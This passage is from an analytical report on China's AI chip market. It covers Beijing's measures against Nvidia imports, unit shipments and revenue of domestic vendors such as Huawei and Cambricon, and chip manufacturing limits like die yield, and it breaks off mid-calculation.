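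The order's scope is still unclear. The Financial Times, which broke the story, first wrote that the order covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips and then removed the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). A month later, the Financial Times again wrote that the CAC had told companies to drop "all Nvidia products". IDC's data fit the narrower version better, because Nvidia probably could not have shipped 678,000 cards in the first half of 2026 if companies had obeyed a full ban.

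Private guidance of this kind has no published text, so a company can't look up its limits or challenge it in court. Companies follow it because they need the regulator's goodwill for other things. The CAC also approves generative AI models before companies can offer them to the public in China, and no internet company wants a chip order to delay that approval.

Regulators had called in chipmakers including Huawei and Baidu to report on how their products compared with Nvidia's, and concluded that domestic chips now matched or beat the ones Nvidia was selling in China, according to Engadget's summary of the Financial Times report. The comparison was with the less powerful chips Nvidia made for China, and it relied partly on information from companies that sell competing chips.

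### Checks at the ports

Until the autumn of 2025, companies could ignore the guidance and still import the cards, because Chinese customs did little to stop chip imports as long as the importer paid duty, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*, published in October. Customs then sent teams to major ports to inspect semiconductor shipments, looking first for H20s and RTX Pro 6000Ds, and coordinated the work with the CAC.

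One of the newspaper's three sources said the checks had since widened to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggling of products that the United States bars from China. Some customs officers also examined whether companies had previously made false declarations, which put buyers at risk over chips they had already installed. Chinese customs did not respond to Reuters' questions, and Nvidia declined to comment, according to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports FT reports*.

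The Financial Times had earlier estimated that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion of Nvidia's top chips in three months of 2025. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 cards, or about 2% of all shipments in a typical quarter of that year. Even if IDC counted smuggled cards, stopping all of them would have barely changed Nvidia's share.

### State-funded data centers and the 80% figure

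On November 5, 2025, Reuters reported the broadest of these measures, which required new data centers that had received any state money to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide case by case on projects further along (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025).

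The restriction could affect many projects because most data centers in China have received some state funding. A Reuters review of tenders found that AI data centers have received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. A private company that accepted a small grant would face the same restriction as a city government. One such company had already halted a project in a northwestern province that was going to use Nvidia chips.

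The evidence for this guidance is weaker than the number of articles repeating the claim suggests. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, who did not identify the agency that issued it, and it was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in certain provinces. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission did not respond to requests for comment. The guidance seems to apply to any foreign chip, however the owner got it. TechInformed points out that this would include faster Nvidia chips bought on the gray market as well as the H20.

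Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a planned government program would spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centers over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of "core technologies, such as chips". Tom's Hardware describes the plan as a draft. Some later coverage mentions a requirement that 80% of chips be domestic, but that figure comes from this plan and is not a general rule for Chinese data centers.

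Even within that program, the 80% is hard to interpret. It could be a share of spending or of units, and "core technologies" may include networking equipment and ordinary processors. Alibaba could also build a data center outside the program with its own money. The plan surfaced only in 2026, so the figure has no bearing on 2025. The November guidance limits data centers with state funding to domestic AI chips, so if the government applies it strictly, the 80% would loosen the rules for them.

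### Half-price electricity

Most Chinese accelerators use more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work. Several internet companies complained about their power bills after regulators steered them away from Nvidia. In response, local governments in provinces with many data centers, such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, offered subsidies that cut large sites' bills by up to 50% if they ran on domestic chips. The Financial Times reported this in November 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, and China Economic Review's *China offers tech giants cheap power* summarizes its report.

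At half price, a data center can use twice as much electricity for the same computation before its bill goes up. That covers a large gap in efficiency. But electricity is a small part of the cost of an accelerator, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a card, with its share of the server and cooling, draws one kilowatt around the clock, and that power costs 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour:

Annual use = 1 kW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 kWh

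Annual bill = 8,760 × 0.4 ≈ 3,500 yuan, or about $490

Saving at half price ≈ $245 a year

Over four years the operator saves about $1,000 per card, roughly a tenth of the price of an H20. That is enough to resolve the complaint about power bills, but a company otherwise free to buy Nvidia chips would not rewrite its software to save that amount.

The subsidies also seem at odds with national policy. According to ChinaTalk, an earlier government plan for greener data centers proposed the "complete elimination" of local discounts for heavy electricity users. Provinces have since offered such discounts, with a condition on the chips used. Trivium China (2025), a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, sees the subsidies as a way to use China's abundant, cheap power, one of its few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure.

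### Import approval for the H200

Regulators could tell companies that Huawei's chips were as good as Nvidia's H20, but the H200 was much faster, so Beijing rationed it. Beijing had already turned to promoting domestic chips by the time the Trump administration agreed to allow H200 sales in December 2025, according to the Associated Press article *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*.

Chinese companies now need their government's permission to import Nvidia chips, even those that comply with US rules, according to 劉's account of Reuters' October 2026 report. By May 2026 the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but they still had to wait for Beijing's approval.

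In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips, The Information reported. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The H200s were for training, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

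That division reserves the H200s for the work hardest to move to domestic chips. According to Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?*, analysts told the South China Morning Post that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to unnamed sources in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The industry ministry and the NDRC did not respond to Reuters.

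The stockpile is at least three times the total that Chinese officials were reportedly considering in July, and almost as many cards as Nvidia shipped in China in the first half of 2026. A senior US official told Congress in mid-July that exports of H200s to China, which includes Hong Kong under US export rules, had been minimal. If that statement and the stockpile figure are both right, nearly all of the 600,000 arrived in under four months. Sellers were unlikely to have sent so many unless they expected Beijing to let them in eventually.

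Prices on the mainland show how scarce the H200 remained. At the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one of Reuters' sources said. That is more than 750,000 yuan per card, including the rest of the server. Nobody has confirmed a sale at that price. A university's procurement result of October 21 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

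A different Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, may matter more for the number of cards Nvidia ships. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of these slower graphics cards, which comply with US rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. That is more than all the cards Nvidia shipped in China in 2025. IDC's forecast for 2026 is too low to include most of them, so IDC either expects them to be delivered after 2026 or did not know about the orders when it made the forecast. If the approval requirement applies to these cards too, Beijing can largely decide whether Nvidia's unit share recovers in 2027.

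### Why companies still want Nvidia

The size of those orders suggests that the case for domestic chips has not persuaded the largest buyers. Their most common reason is the time and money it takes to leave CUDA. One researcher estimated that moving an established operation to Ascend adds at least 50% to a project's time and expense, according to *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post. This is a single estimate, and the true figure must vary a great deal between projects. A large company may be able to afford the expense, but by this estimate a model that would have taken six months would take at least nine, and competitors could release theirs first.

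Performance is another reason Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips, mainly for training. The Associated Press reports in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* that Huawei's Ascend 950 series is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, but analysts told the AP that advanced training, including DeepSeek's, still depends on Nvidia. DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to Ascend chips, so at least one leading lab is willing to do the software work needed to use them.

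Demand for chips in China also exceeds supply, according to an analyst quoted in the same article, so a company that can't get enough Ascend cards may want Nvidia's even if it has no preference between them. Each company gains from having the best chips this year, whereas the government also wants to give Chinese vendors enough customers to improve and to avoid relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

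### Which measures came early enough to affect the 2025 count?

Data centers usually choose their accelerators months before the cards arrive, so government measures from the autumn of 2025 could have only a limited effect on IDC's shipment figures for that year.

| Date | Measure | Evidence | Shipments it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Shanghai's target of 50% domestic chips by 2025 | Published guidelines | All of 2025 |
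| 2024 | Energy quotas that favored Huawei chips; Ascend tenders by China Mobile | Chinese press; public tenders | All of 2025 |
| 2025 | "Implicit directives" in local computing centers | Reuters' description | All of 2025 |
| July 31, 2025 | Summons of Nvidia over the H20 | Official statement | Second half of 2025 |
| By August 12, 2025 | Notices against using the H20 | Unnamed sources | Second half of 2025 |
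| August 2025 | National 50% requirement | One industry adviser | Late 2025, if it existed |
| Mid-September 2025 | Order to cancel the RTX Pro 6000D | Unnamed sources | Last months of 2025 |
| By October 2025 | Inspections at ports | Unnamed sources | Last months of 2025 |
| By November 2025 | Domestic chips only in state-funded data centers | Two unnamed sources | Mainly 2026 |
| By November 2025 | Electricity discounts of up to 50% | Unnamed sources | Mainly 2026 |
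| December 2025 | Huawei and Cambricon added to a procurement list | Financial Times report | 2026 |
| July 2026 | Limited approvals for H200 imports | Unnamed sources | Second half of 2026 |
| 2026 | 80% domestic share in a five-year building program | Report on a draft plan | After 2026 |

Nvidia's share fell from at most 70% in 2024 to about 64% in the first half of 2025, before any of that summer's national measures. Of the policies in the table, only purchases by state bodies, the local targets and the energy quotas could have contributed to the decline.

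Nvidia's share then dropped to about 47% in the second half. Sales of the H20 in that period come close to a test of whether Beijing's pressure contributed, because Nvidia had US licenses to sell the chip from August. Washington's demand for 15% of the revenue may have made Nvidia slightly less willing to sell, and some customers had stocked up before April, but sales did not recover while Beijing was telling companies not to buy the chip.

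Without the guidance, Nvidia's share for 2025 might have been about 59% instead of 55%. This estimate assumes that Nvidia would have sold $4 billion worth of H20s between August and December, half of the $8 billion in sales that it said the American ban would cost it in a single quarter. At $10,000 to $12,000 each, that is about 370,000 cards. The estimate also assumes that companies would have bought these cards on top of everything else, which seems a reasonable guess because chips were in short supply and most of the cards would probably have been extra purchases. If each had replaced a Chinese card, Nvidia's share would have been about 64%.

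The other measures from the autumn would have mattered less in 2025. Even 100,000 canceled RTX Pro 6000Ds would account for only about one percentage point of market share. The rule for state-funded data centers had at most two or three months to take effect, and it applied most strictly to projects that had yet to receive most of their hardware. Removing an installed card would not lower IDC's count, because IDC counts shipments. If the owner resold the card, though, the buyer would need one fewer from a vendor.

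These policies were in force throughout the first half of 2026, and Nvidia's share fell to 34%. It is difficult to say how much of that drop Beijing caused, because almost no H200s had left for China by July under either government's rules. The second half of the year is a better test of Chinese policy. IDC's forecast implies shipments of 2.8 million cards in those six months. If all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had also entered the mainland by December, they would have made up about 18% of the combined total.

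## Which companies made the 1.65 million Chinese chips?

Huawei supplied 812,000 of the 1.65 million cards that IDC credits to Chinese vendors in 2025. Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and the independent designer Cambricon supplied another 497,000, and smaller companies, mostly GPU designers, supplied the rest. These companies design the chips and rely on others to manufacture them.

The chipmakers differ in whom they sell to. T-Head and Kunlunxin belong to companies that use huge numbers of chips themselves, while Cambricon relies entirely on outside customers. Huawei sells chips to others and also uses them to run its own cloud service.

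| Vendor | Cards in 2025 | Main accelerators | Class | Main outlet | Owner or stock exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | Ascend 910B and 910C; 950 from 2026 | Non-GPU | Open market and its own cloud | Unlisted |
| T-Head | 265,000 | Zhenwu 810E | Non-GPU | Probably mostly Alibaba | Alibaba |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | P800; M100 planned for 2026 | Non-GPU | Baidu and outside customers | Baidu |
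| Cambricon | 116,000 | Siyuan 590; 690 planned for 2026 | Non-GPU | Open market | Shanghai |
| Hygon | roughly 82,000 | DCU series | GPU | Open market | Shanghai |
| MetaX | roughly 66,000 | Xiyun C series | GPU | Open market | Shanghai |
| Iluvatar CoreX | roughly 50,000 | Tiangai and Zhikai series | GPU | Open market | Hong Kong |

### Huawei

Huawei launched the Ascend 310 in 2018 and the more powerful Ascend 910 in 2019. Its main products in 2025 were two descendants of the 910, the 910B and the 910C. The 910B has one processor die, and the 910C has two in a single package, which makes it roughly a pair of 910Bs. Reuters did not report how many of each were among the 812,000.

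The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend units in 2025, close to the 812,000 shipments IDC counted. Epoch AI may have had IDC's figure when it made its estimate, so this is weak confirmation. But its model-by-model breakdown for 2026 counts finished chips, which is consistent with IDC having counted whole chips and not dies. Epoch AI's figures also make the US government's estimate of 200,000 look too low.

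Huawei increasingly sells Ascend chips in whole clusters, which it calls SuperPoDs or supernodes. A cluster is a set of cabinets whose chips are linked fast enough that software can treat them as one machine. In his September 2025 speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, rotating chairman Xu Zhijun, also known as Eric Xu, said that mainland China will lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, so Huawei intends to meet demand by joining more chips together.

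The cluster Huawei sold in 2025 was the Atlas 900 A3, which holds up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei launched it in March and had deployed more than 300 by mid-September for just over 20 customers, an average of about 15 each. The customers were in internet services, telecommunications, manufacturing and other sectors. Fully equipped, 300 clusters would contain about 115,000 chips, or 14% of the Huawei cards that IDC counted for the year.

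A year later Huawei put the number of 910C clusters at more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The roughly 700 clusters added that year would hold about 270,000 chips. IDC's figures imply that Huawei shipped a little over a million cards from July 2025 to June 2026, nearly the same period. So perhaps a quarter of its cards went into these clusters, and most of the others probably went into ordinary servers.

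Selling clusters gives Huawei an advantage over smaller Chinese vendors, which seldom make their own switches, optical links and cloud software. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than half of China's domestic high-end accelerator shipments in 2026, citing the company's skill in system integration. Buyers of a cluster, however, become tied to Huawei for much more than the processor.

#### The 950 generation

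In 2026 Huawei began to replace the 910C with the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor die but different memory. Each version suits one of the two stages of inference. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and memory speed matters most.

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems and gave it cheaper, slower memory, which Epoch AI estimates delivers 1.6 TB per second. The 950DT, for decode and training, has 144 GB of memory that delivers 4 TB per second, the same speed as the H20's. Epoch AI suspects that Huawei divided the product this way because it could not get enough fast memory for every chip.

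A cloud company can use the two versions together by sending each prompt to a 950PR and passing the intermediate results to a 950DT. This works well for a large inference service with a steady flow of requests, but a small buyer with one server has less use for specialized chips. Huawei also sells the 950PR on its own as a card, the Atlas 350.

The 910C has not disappeared. In Epoch AI's median estimate, Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026:

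- 750,000 of the 950PR
- 430,000 of the 910C
- 320,000 of the 950DT

IDC counted 572,000 Huawei cards in the first half of the year. If Huawei ships everything it produces, the estimate implies another 930,000 in the second half, over 60% more than in the first. Most of the 950DTs were due in those months, so an increase is plausible, but 930,000 is a lot to deliver in half a year.

#### The road map

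Huawei used to disclose little about future Ascend chips. In September 2025 it published dates for three generations, promising a new one about every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. A year later it moved some of the dates forward.

| Chip | Date given in September 2025 | Date or status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | On sale |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 950 clusters in commercial use |
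| Ascend 960DT | Fourth quarter of 2027, as a single Ascend 960 | First quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | Fourth quarter of 2027, as a single Ascend 960 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | No new date reported |

The 960DT therefore moved up by three quarters and the 960PR by one. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The earlier launch dates only indicate when the first units will arrive, and a company short of manufacturing capacity may launch a chip on time and still deliver few of them for months.

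Huawei's plans for clusters have also changed. In 2025 Xu described an Atlas 950 cluster of up to 8,192 chips, in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square meters, and an Atlas 960 cluster of up to 15,488 chips. The Ascend 960 cluster that Huawei presented in September 2026 has 4,096 chips. Huawei may still build the 15,488-chip version, but few customers need 15,000 chips in one machine, and a smaller unit is easier to sell and install. The new cluster also uses optical links placed close to the chips, which Huawei says save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

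#### Customers and accounts

The best-known outside buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips are state telecom companies such as China Mobile, but Huawei Cloud is also an important user. It rented out clusters of 910Cs under the name CloudMatrix384. It planned to offer Ascend 950 clusters to customers in China from September 30, 2026, and in other countries from November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Any Ascend chips Huawei installs abroad for this service should fall outside IDC's count for China.

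Huawei's accounts are little help in checking IDC's figure of 812,000 cards. The company had revenue of 880.9 billion yuan and a net profit of 68 billion in 2025, according to TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report* (2026), but those totals include phones, network equipment and cars. If each Ascend card had brought in 56,000 yuan, about what Cambricon earned per card, all 812,000 would have brought in 45 billion yuan, or 5% of Huawei's revenue. IDC's figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of two without the error showing in the group's results. Cards that Huawei keeps for its own cloud also bring in no sales revenue when they ship.

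The same accounts show why smaller rivals find it hard to keep up. Huawei spent 192.3 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, while Cambricon spent 1.17 billion. Only part of Huawei's budget went to Ascend, but even 2% of it would be more than three times Cambricon's total.

### T-Head and Kunlunxin

T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, shipped more cards in 2025 than Kunlunxin and Cambricon combined. Alibaba did not unveil its current accelerator, the Zhenwu 810E, until January 2026, so the T-Head cards IDC counted must have been older designs or Zhenwu chips that Alibaba was already using but had not announced. Tom's Hardware describes the 810E as largely comparable to Nvidia's H20, with the same 96 GB of memory.

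T-Head could ship so many chips before officially launching one because it had an internal customer, Alibaba. Alibaba's engineers can adapt their own models to a new chip, tolerate its faults and report them directly to the designers. T-Head needs a sales force and finished documentation only for outside customers, which it now has.

Kunlunxin also began by supplying its parent, Baidu, but it has probably gone further in selling to others, judging by the orders it has won from China Mobile. Its main product in 2025 was the P800. That November, Baidu announced two successors, the M100 for 2026 and the M300 for 2027, and new clusters to hold them.

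Tom's Hardware reports that Kunlunxin also offers software that translates CUDA code to run on its chips. Baidu needs this less because it has tuned its own model-building framework, PaddlePaddle, for Kunlunxin's hardware. Outside customers are more likely to have years of code written for Nvidia's chips.

Together the two shipped 381,000 cards, or 23% of the Chinese total. IDC's numbers for them are hard to check because many of these cards were probably never sold to outside buyers.

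### Cambricon

Cambricon (寒武纪) is the best test of IDC's count because it publishes both revenue and units. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2016, and it listed in Shanghai in 2020. It made its first annual profit as a listed company in 2025 (Zheng, *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit Since Listing*).

Cambricon's 2025 annual report (寒武纪, *2025年年度报告*, 2026) lists sales of 117,436 "intelligent chips and boards". IDC's figure is about 116,000, just over 1% lower. Cambricon published the report in mid-March, more than two weeks before Reuters reported IDC's data, so IDC could have used the company's number. If it did, the match doesn't show how well IDC estimates sales by vendors that don't publish unit figures.

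The two figures may also cover slightly different products. Cambricon's category includes small chips for edge devices, such as cameras and industrial equipment, as well as data-center cards. The company had 857,057 units in stock at the end of the year, seven times its annual sales, and most of those are probably edge chips. But edge products brought in only 3.4 million yuan, so not many of the 117,436 units sold can have been edge chips. If they sold for 300 yuan each, a price chosen only for illustration, there would be about 11,000 of them, and IDC's figure for data-center cards would be about 9% too high.

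#### What the revenue implies about price

Cambricon's data-center products brought in 6.48 billion yuan, nearly all of its revenue. Using IDC's count:

Revenue per card = 6,477 million yuan ÷ 116,000 ≈ 55,800 yuan, or about $7,800

Direct cost per card = 2,901 million yuan ÷ 116,000 ≈ 25,000 yuan

Gross profit per card ≈ 30,800 yuan

The average Cambricon card cost $7,800, somewhat less than an H20 and far more than a small card for analyzing video would likely cost. Cambricon therefore can't have reached 116,000 cards mainly by selling cheap ones.

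The average could still combine very different prices. If 80,000 cards had sold for 75,000 yuan each, the other 36,000 would have needed to sell for only about 13,000 yuan each to give the same total. Cambricon does not publish sales by model. *寒武纪（688256）*, a broker's report (方, 2025), names the Siyuan 590 as the company's latest data-center series, but the product list in Cambricon's annual report stops at the older Siyuan 370.

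The 55,800 yuan average differs from the price a buyer would see. The revenue includes complete servers that Cambricon builds around its cards, which raises the average. The revenue excludes value-added tax and any markup a server maker adds when it resells a card, so the final customer may pay more. The calculation also doesn't account for speed, so it can't show whether the card was better value than the H20.

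Cambricon's average revenue per card seems to have changed little in 2026. *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the company's revenue more than doubled in the first half of the year, which puts it above 5.76 billion yuan. IDC puts Cambricon's share for the same months at 5%, or about 100,000 cards, so each card brought in at least 57,600 yuan on average. Because the 5% is rounded, that minimum could be anywhere from about 52,000 to 64,000 yuan.

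#### Customers

Cambricon sells to telecom companies, banks and internet companies, and five customers account for 88.66% of its revenue. The largest spent 1.7 billion yuan in 2025, a quarter of the total. Four of the five were new that year and together supplied 70% of revenue. Cambricon does not name them.

Such a sudden change in customers explains how revenue could rise by 453% in one year. It also makes Cambricon fragile, because the company could lose a quarter of its sales if one large buyer switched to Huawei or to a chip of its own. The newsletter writer leonliao, who covers China's AI industry, points out that Cambricon has no parent company with a cloud business to guarantee orders. Its chips also can't run CUDA code directly.

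Cambricon's market value passed 1 trillion yuan at the end of June 2026, over 150 times its 2025 revenue, but by August 10 its shares had fallen about 30% from their peak. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expects to sell more than 500,000 accelerators, without giving a year. At its first-half pace of about 100,000 accelerators, it will not reach that number in 2026.

### Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX

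The next three vendors design GPUs and together shipped roughly 200,000 cards in 2025, fewer than T-Head alone. Their chips work more like Nvidia's than Ascend or Siyuan chips do, which can make it easier for customers to move existing software to them. None has a large internet company as its parent.

Hygon mainly makes central processors for servers, but it also makes accelerators, the DCU series. Hygon's annual report, 海光信息's *2025年年度报告* (2026), shows that dividends of 557 million yuan were 21.88% of the year's net profit, which puts the profit at about 2.54 billion yuan. Cambricon's profit was lower, at 2.06 billion yuan, although it shipped more AI cards. Central processors must have contributed much of Hygon's profit, so the profit can't be used to check IDC's figure of about 82,000 Hygon cards.

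A company that sells both CPUs and AI accelerators can offer a server maker the two most important chips in an AI server, and it can use the profit from one to pay for the other. MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX don't have that second source of profit.

MetaX, which listed in Shanghai in December 2025, sells the Xiyun C series for training and inference. TrendForce reports that the company lost money in 2025, but much less than in 2024. Iluvatar CoreX, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, sells separate lines for training (Tiangai) and inference (Zhikai).

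In Iluvatar CoreX's *Annual Report 2025*, the chairperson promises to give software tools and developer support the same priority as the chips. This is expensive for a company of its size, because if it spent as much on software as Huawei, its software cost per card would be about 16 times Huawei's. Compatibility with Nvidia's way of programming reduces the cost, but the company still has to test each new model on its own hardware.

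### The unnamed vendors

These seven vendors account for all but roughly 140,000 of the Chinese cards, and IDC probably divided the rest among four companies. Besides Tencent, the most obvious candidates are Moore Threads, Biren and Enflame.

Moore Threads, a GPU designer that listed in Shanghai in December 2025, had revenue of 1.505 billion yuan that year and a loss of 1.024 billion, according to gmt8press' *Revenue surged by 243.37%!* (2026). At Cambricon's revenue per card, that would equal 27,000 cards. Its flagship for data centers is the MTT S5000, but it also sells graphics cards for ordinary computers, which should not be in IDC's count.

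Biren, another GPU designer, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) puts its revenue for the first half of 2026 at $183.9 million, nearly 2,000% more than a year earlier. That implies revenue of less than $10 million in the first half of 2025, enough for little more than 1,000 cards at Cambricon's average price. Unless its sales rose sharply in the second half of 2025, Biren accounts for very little of the remainder.

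Enflame sells accelerator cards and complete clusters for data centers. Tencent is a large shareholder, and the company applied in 2026 to list in Shanghai. Enflame may have shipped more than either of the others, since a single internet company can buy tens of thousands of cards.

At Cambricon's average price, 140,000 cards would have cost 7.8 billion yuan, five times what Moore Threads earned in the year. Probably either the unnamed vendors sold much cheaper cards, or one of them supplied many cards to an owner or close partner.

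### Why Alibaba and Baidu don't leave it to Huawei

A cloud company that buys a chip pays for the designer's profit as well as for the silicon. Cambricon's accounts give an idea of how much it could save. Cambricon made a gross profit of about 30,800 yuan on each card and spent 1.17 billion yuan on research and development. A cloud company with the same costs would recover that spending if it used its own chip in place of about 38,000 bought ones a year:

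1,169 million yuan ÷ 30,800 yuan per card ≈ 38,000 cards

T-Head shipped seven times that break-even number and Kunlunxin three times. If development cost five times as much as at Cambricon, the break-even point would rise to about 190,000 cards, which only T-Head would pass. The calculation assumes that the chip is as good as one the company could buy, which is hard to achieve. A failed design costs the development money and leaves the company short of computing power for a year or more.

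Money is only one reason internet companies design their own chips. A company that knows which models it will run can leave out features it doesn't need, and having its own chip helps it bargain with Nvidia or Huawei. The supply of foreign chips in China has also depended on decisions in Washington and Beijing that buyers could not predict. TrendForce's Frank Kung expects internet companies' own chips to keep gaining ground because of geopolitical uncertainty and Beijing's drive for self-reliance, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

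TrendForce estimates that chips designed by Chinese internet companies had 20% of China's AI server market in 2025 and forecasts 23% for 2026. It gives other Chinese suppliers 46% for 2025 and foreign suppliers 34%. In IDC's count, T-Head and Kunlunxin had less than 10% of the market and foreign vendors had 59%. The two firms evidently measure different things, and TrendForce's lower foreign share is in line with the estimates that leave out Nvidia's cheaper cards. Their figures are closer for the split among Chinese chips, where internet companies' own designs make up 30% by TrendForce's figures and 23% by IDC's, which exclude Tencent.

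Huawei Cloud competes with Alibaba and Baidu for customers, which gives both companies a reason not to rely on Huawei's chips, even though Washington can't stop them from buying those chips in China. When chips are scarce, Huawei has to choose between filling a rival's order and adding capacity to its own cloud service. Huawei would also learn from a large order how fast the rival planned to grow.

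A company that buys a few thousand single Huawei cards can install another vendor's cards alongside them, but switching is harder for one that builds its data center around the cabinets, cables and software of Huawei's clusters. Huawei has tried to ease worries about this dependence by publishing the specifications of its cluster links, UnifiedBus, and by promising to make most of its Ascend software open source. Xu said Huawei intends to make its money from AI hardware. Open software makes it easier to adapt a model to Ascend, but customers can still buy the chips only from Huawei.

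There is little public evidence of how much these reasons for caution affect what companies buy. Deng reports that China's largest internet companies are quickly adding processors from Huawei and Cambricon, so any reluctance has not stopped them from buying. It may have helped Cambricon, though. T-Head and Kunlunxin also belong to rivals, so an internet company that would rather not finance a competitor's cloud has few large Chinese suppliers to choose from.

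## What limits how many AI chips China can make?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to have been the tightest limit on Huawei in 2025. The company had more processor dies than it could pair with memory. Nearly all its HBM came from South Korea, and many of its dies came from TSMC in Taiwan. US controls now restrict both sources, so the 812,000 Huawei cards that IDC counted for 2025 are a poor guide to what China can make in its own factories.

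| Step | Suppliers | Bottleneck | US control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor die | TSMC until 2024; SMIC | Low yield; many designers competing for SMIC's capacity | Entity List; rule on foreign-made chips; limits on equipment for SMIC |
| Memory stacks | Samsung and SK Hynix, through intermediaries; CXMT just starting | Almost no Chinese production | HBM controls of December 2024 |
| Packaging and testing | Chinese firms | Each failure wastes good dies and memory | Limits on a few tools |

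### The processor die

A chip factory prints circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across, and then cuts the wafer into dies. The two dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C measure about 665 square millimeters each.

Huawei cannot legally order AI chips from TSMC. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of foreign companies that suppliers need a license to sell to. In 2020 it extended the license requirement to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American equipment or software. The extended rule covers TSMC and the South Korean memory makers.

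Huawei obtained TSMC dies anyway, through a Chinese company called Sophgo. Epoch AI estimates that it bought about $500 million worth of wafers this way in 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies. The two figures are compatible. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, which have room for about 4 million dies of this size. About 72% of those dies would have to work to reach 2.9 million. In November 2024, after the purchases came to light, the US government told TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, which left other Chinese designers more dependent on SMIC too.

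SMIC makes Ascend dies on a "7-nanometer-class" process, an industry label for a generation of manufacturing that TSMC reached in 2018. The best machines for printing such fine circuits use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Netherlands has never let it ship one to China. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each pass takes machine time and must line up with the one before, which probably lowers yield and efficiency, according to a Taiwanese newspaper that TrendForce cites.

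SMIC has been on the US Entity List since December 2020, and US rules from October 2022 restrict American equipment for any Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. But Patel and colleagues point out that ASML can still sell China the NXT:1980, a deep ultraviolet machine good enough for 7-nanometer-class chips. Japan and the Netherlands also often match new American rules six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to stock up.

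### What a change in yield does

Yield is the share of chips from a production line that work. It falls quickly as dies get larger, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered at random:

Yield = e^(−defects per square millimeter × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 137 square millimeters. If 70% of Kirin dies work, the defect rate is about 0.0026 per square millimeter. The table applies that rate to the Ascend dies and uses a standard formula to calculate how many fit on a round wafer.

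| Die | Area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 70% | about 460 | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% | about 143 | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% | about 80 | about 14 |

Both Ascend chips use two dies, and a wafer would provide enough for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller. Actual yields may be higher, since a maker can switch off a faulty section of a die and sell the rest.

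Now suppose that SMIC processes 10,000 wafers of 910C dies:

At 18% yield: 10,000 × 80 × 0.18 = 144,000 dies, enough for 72,000 chips

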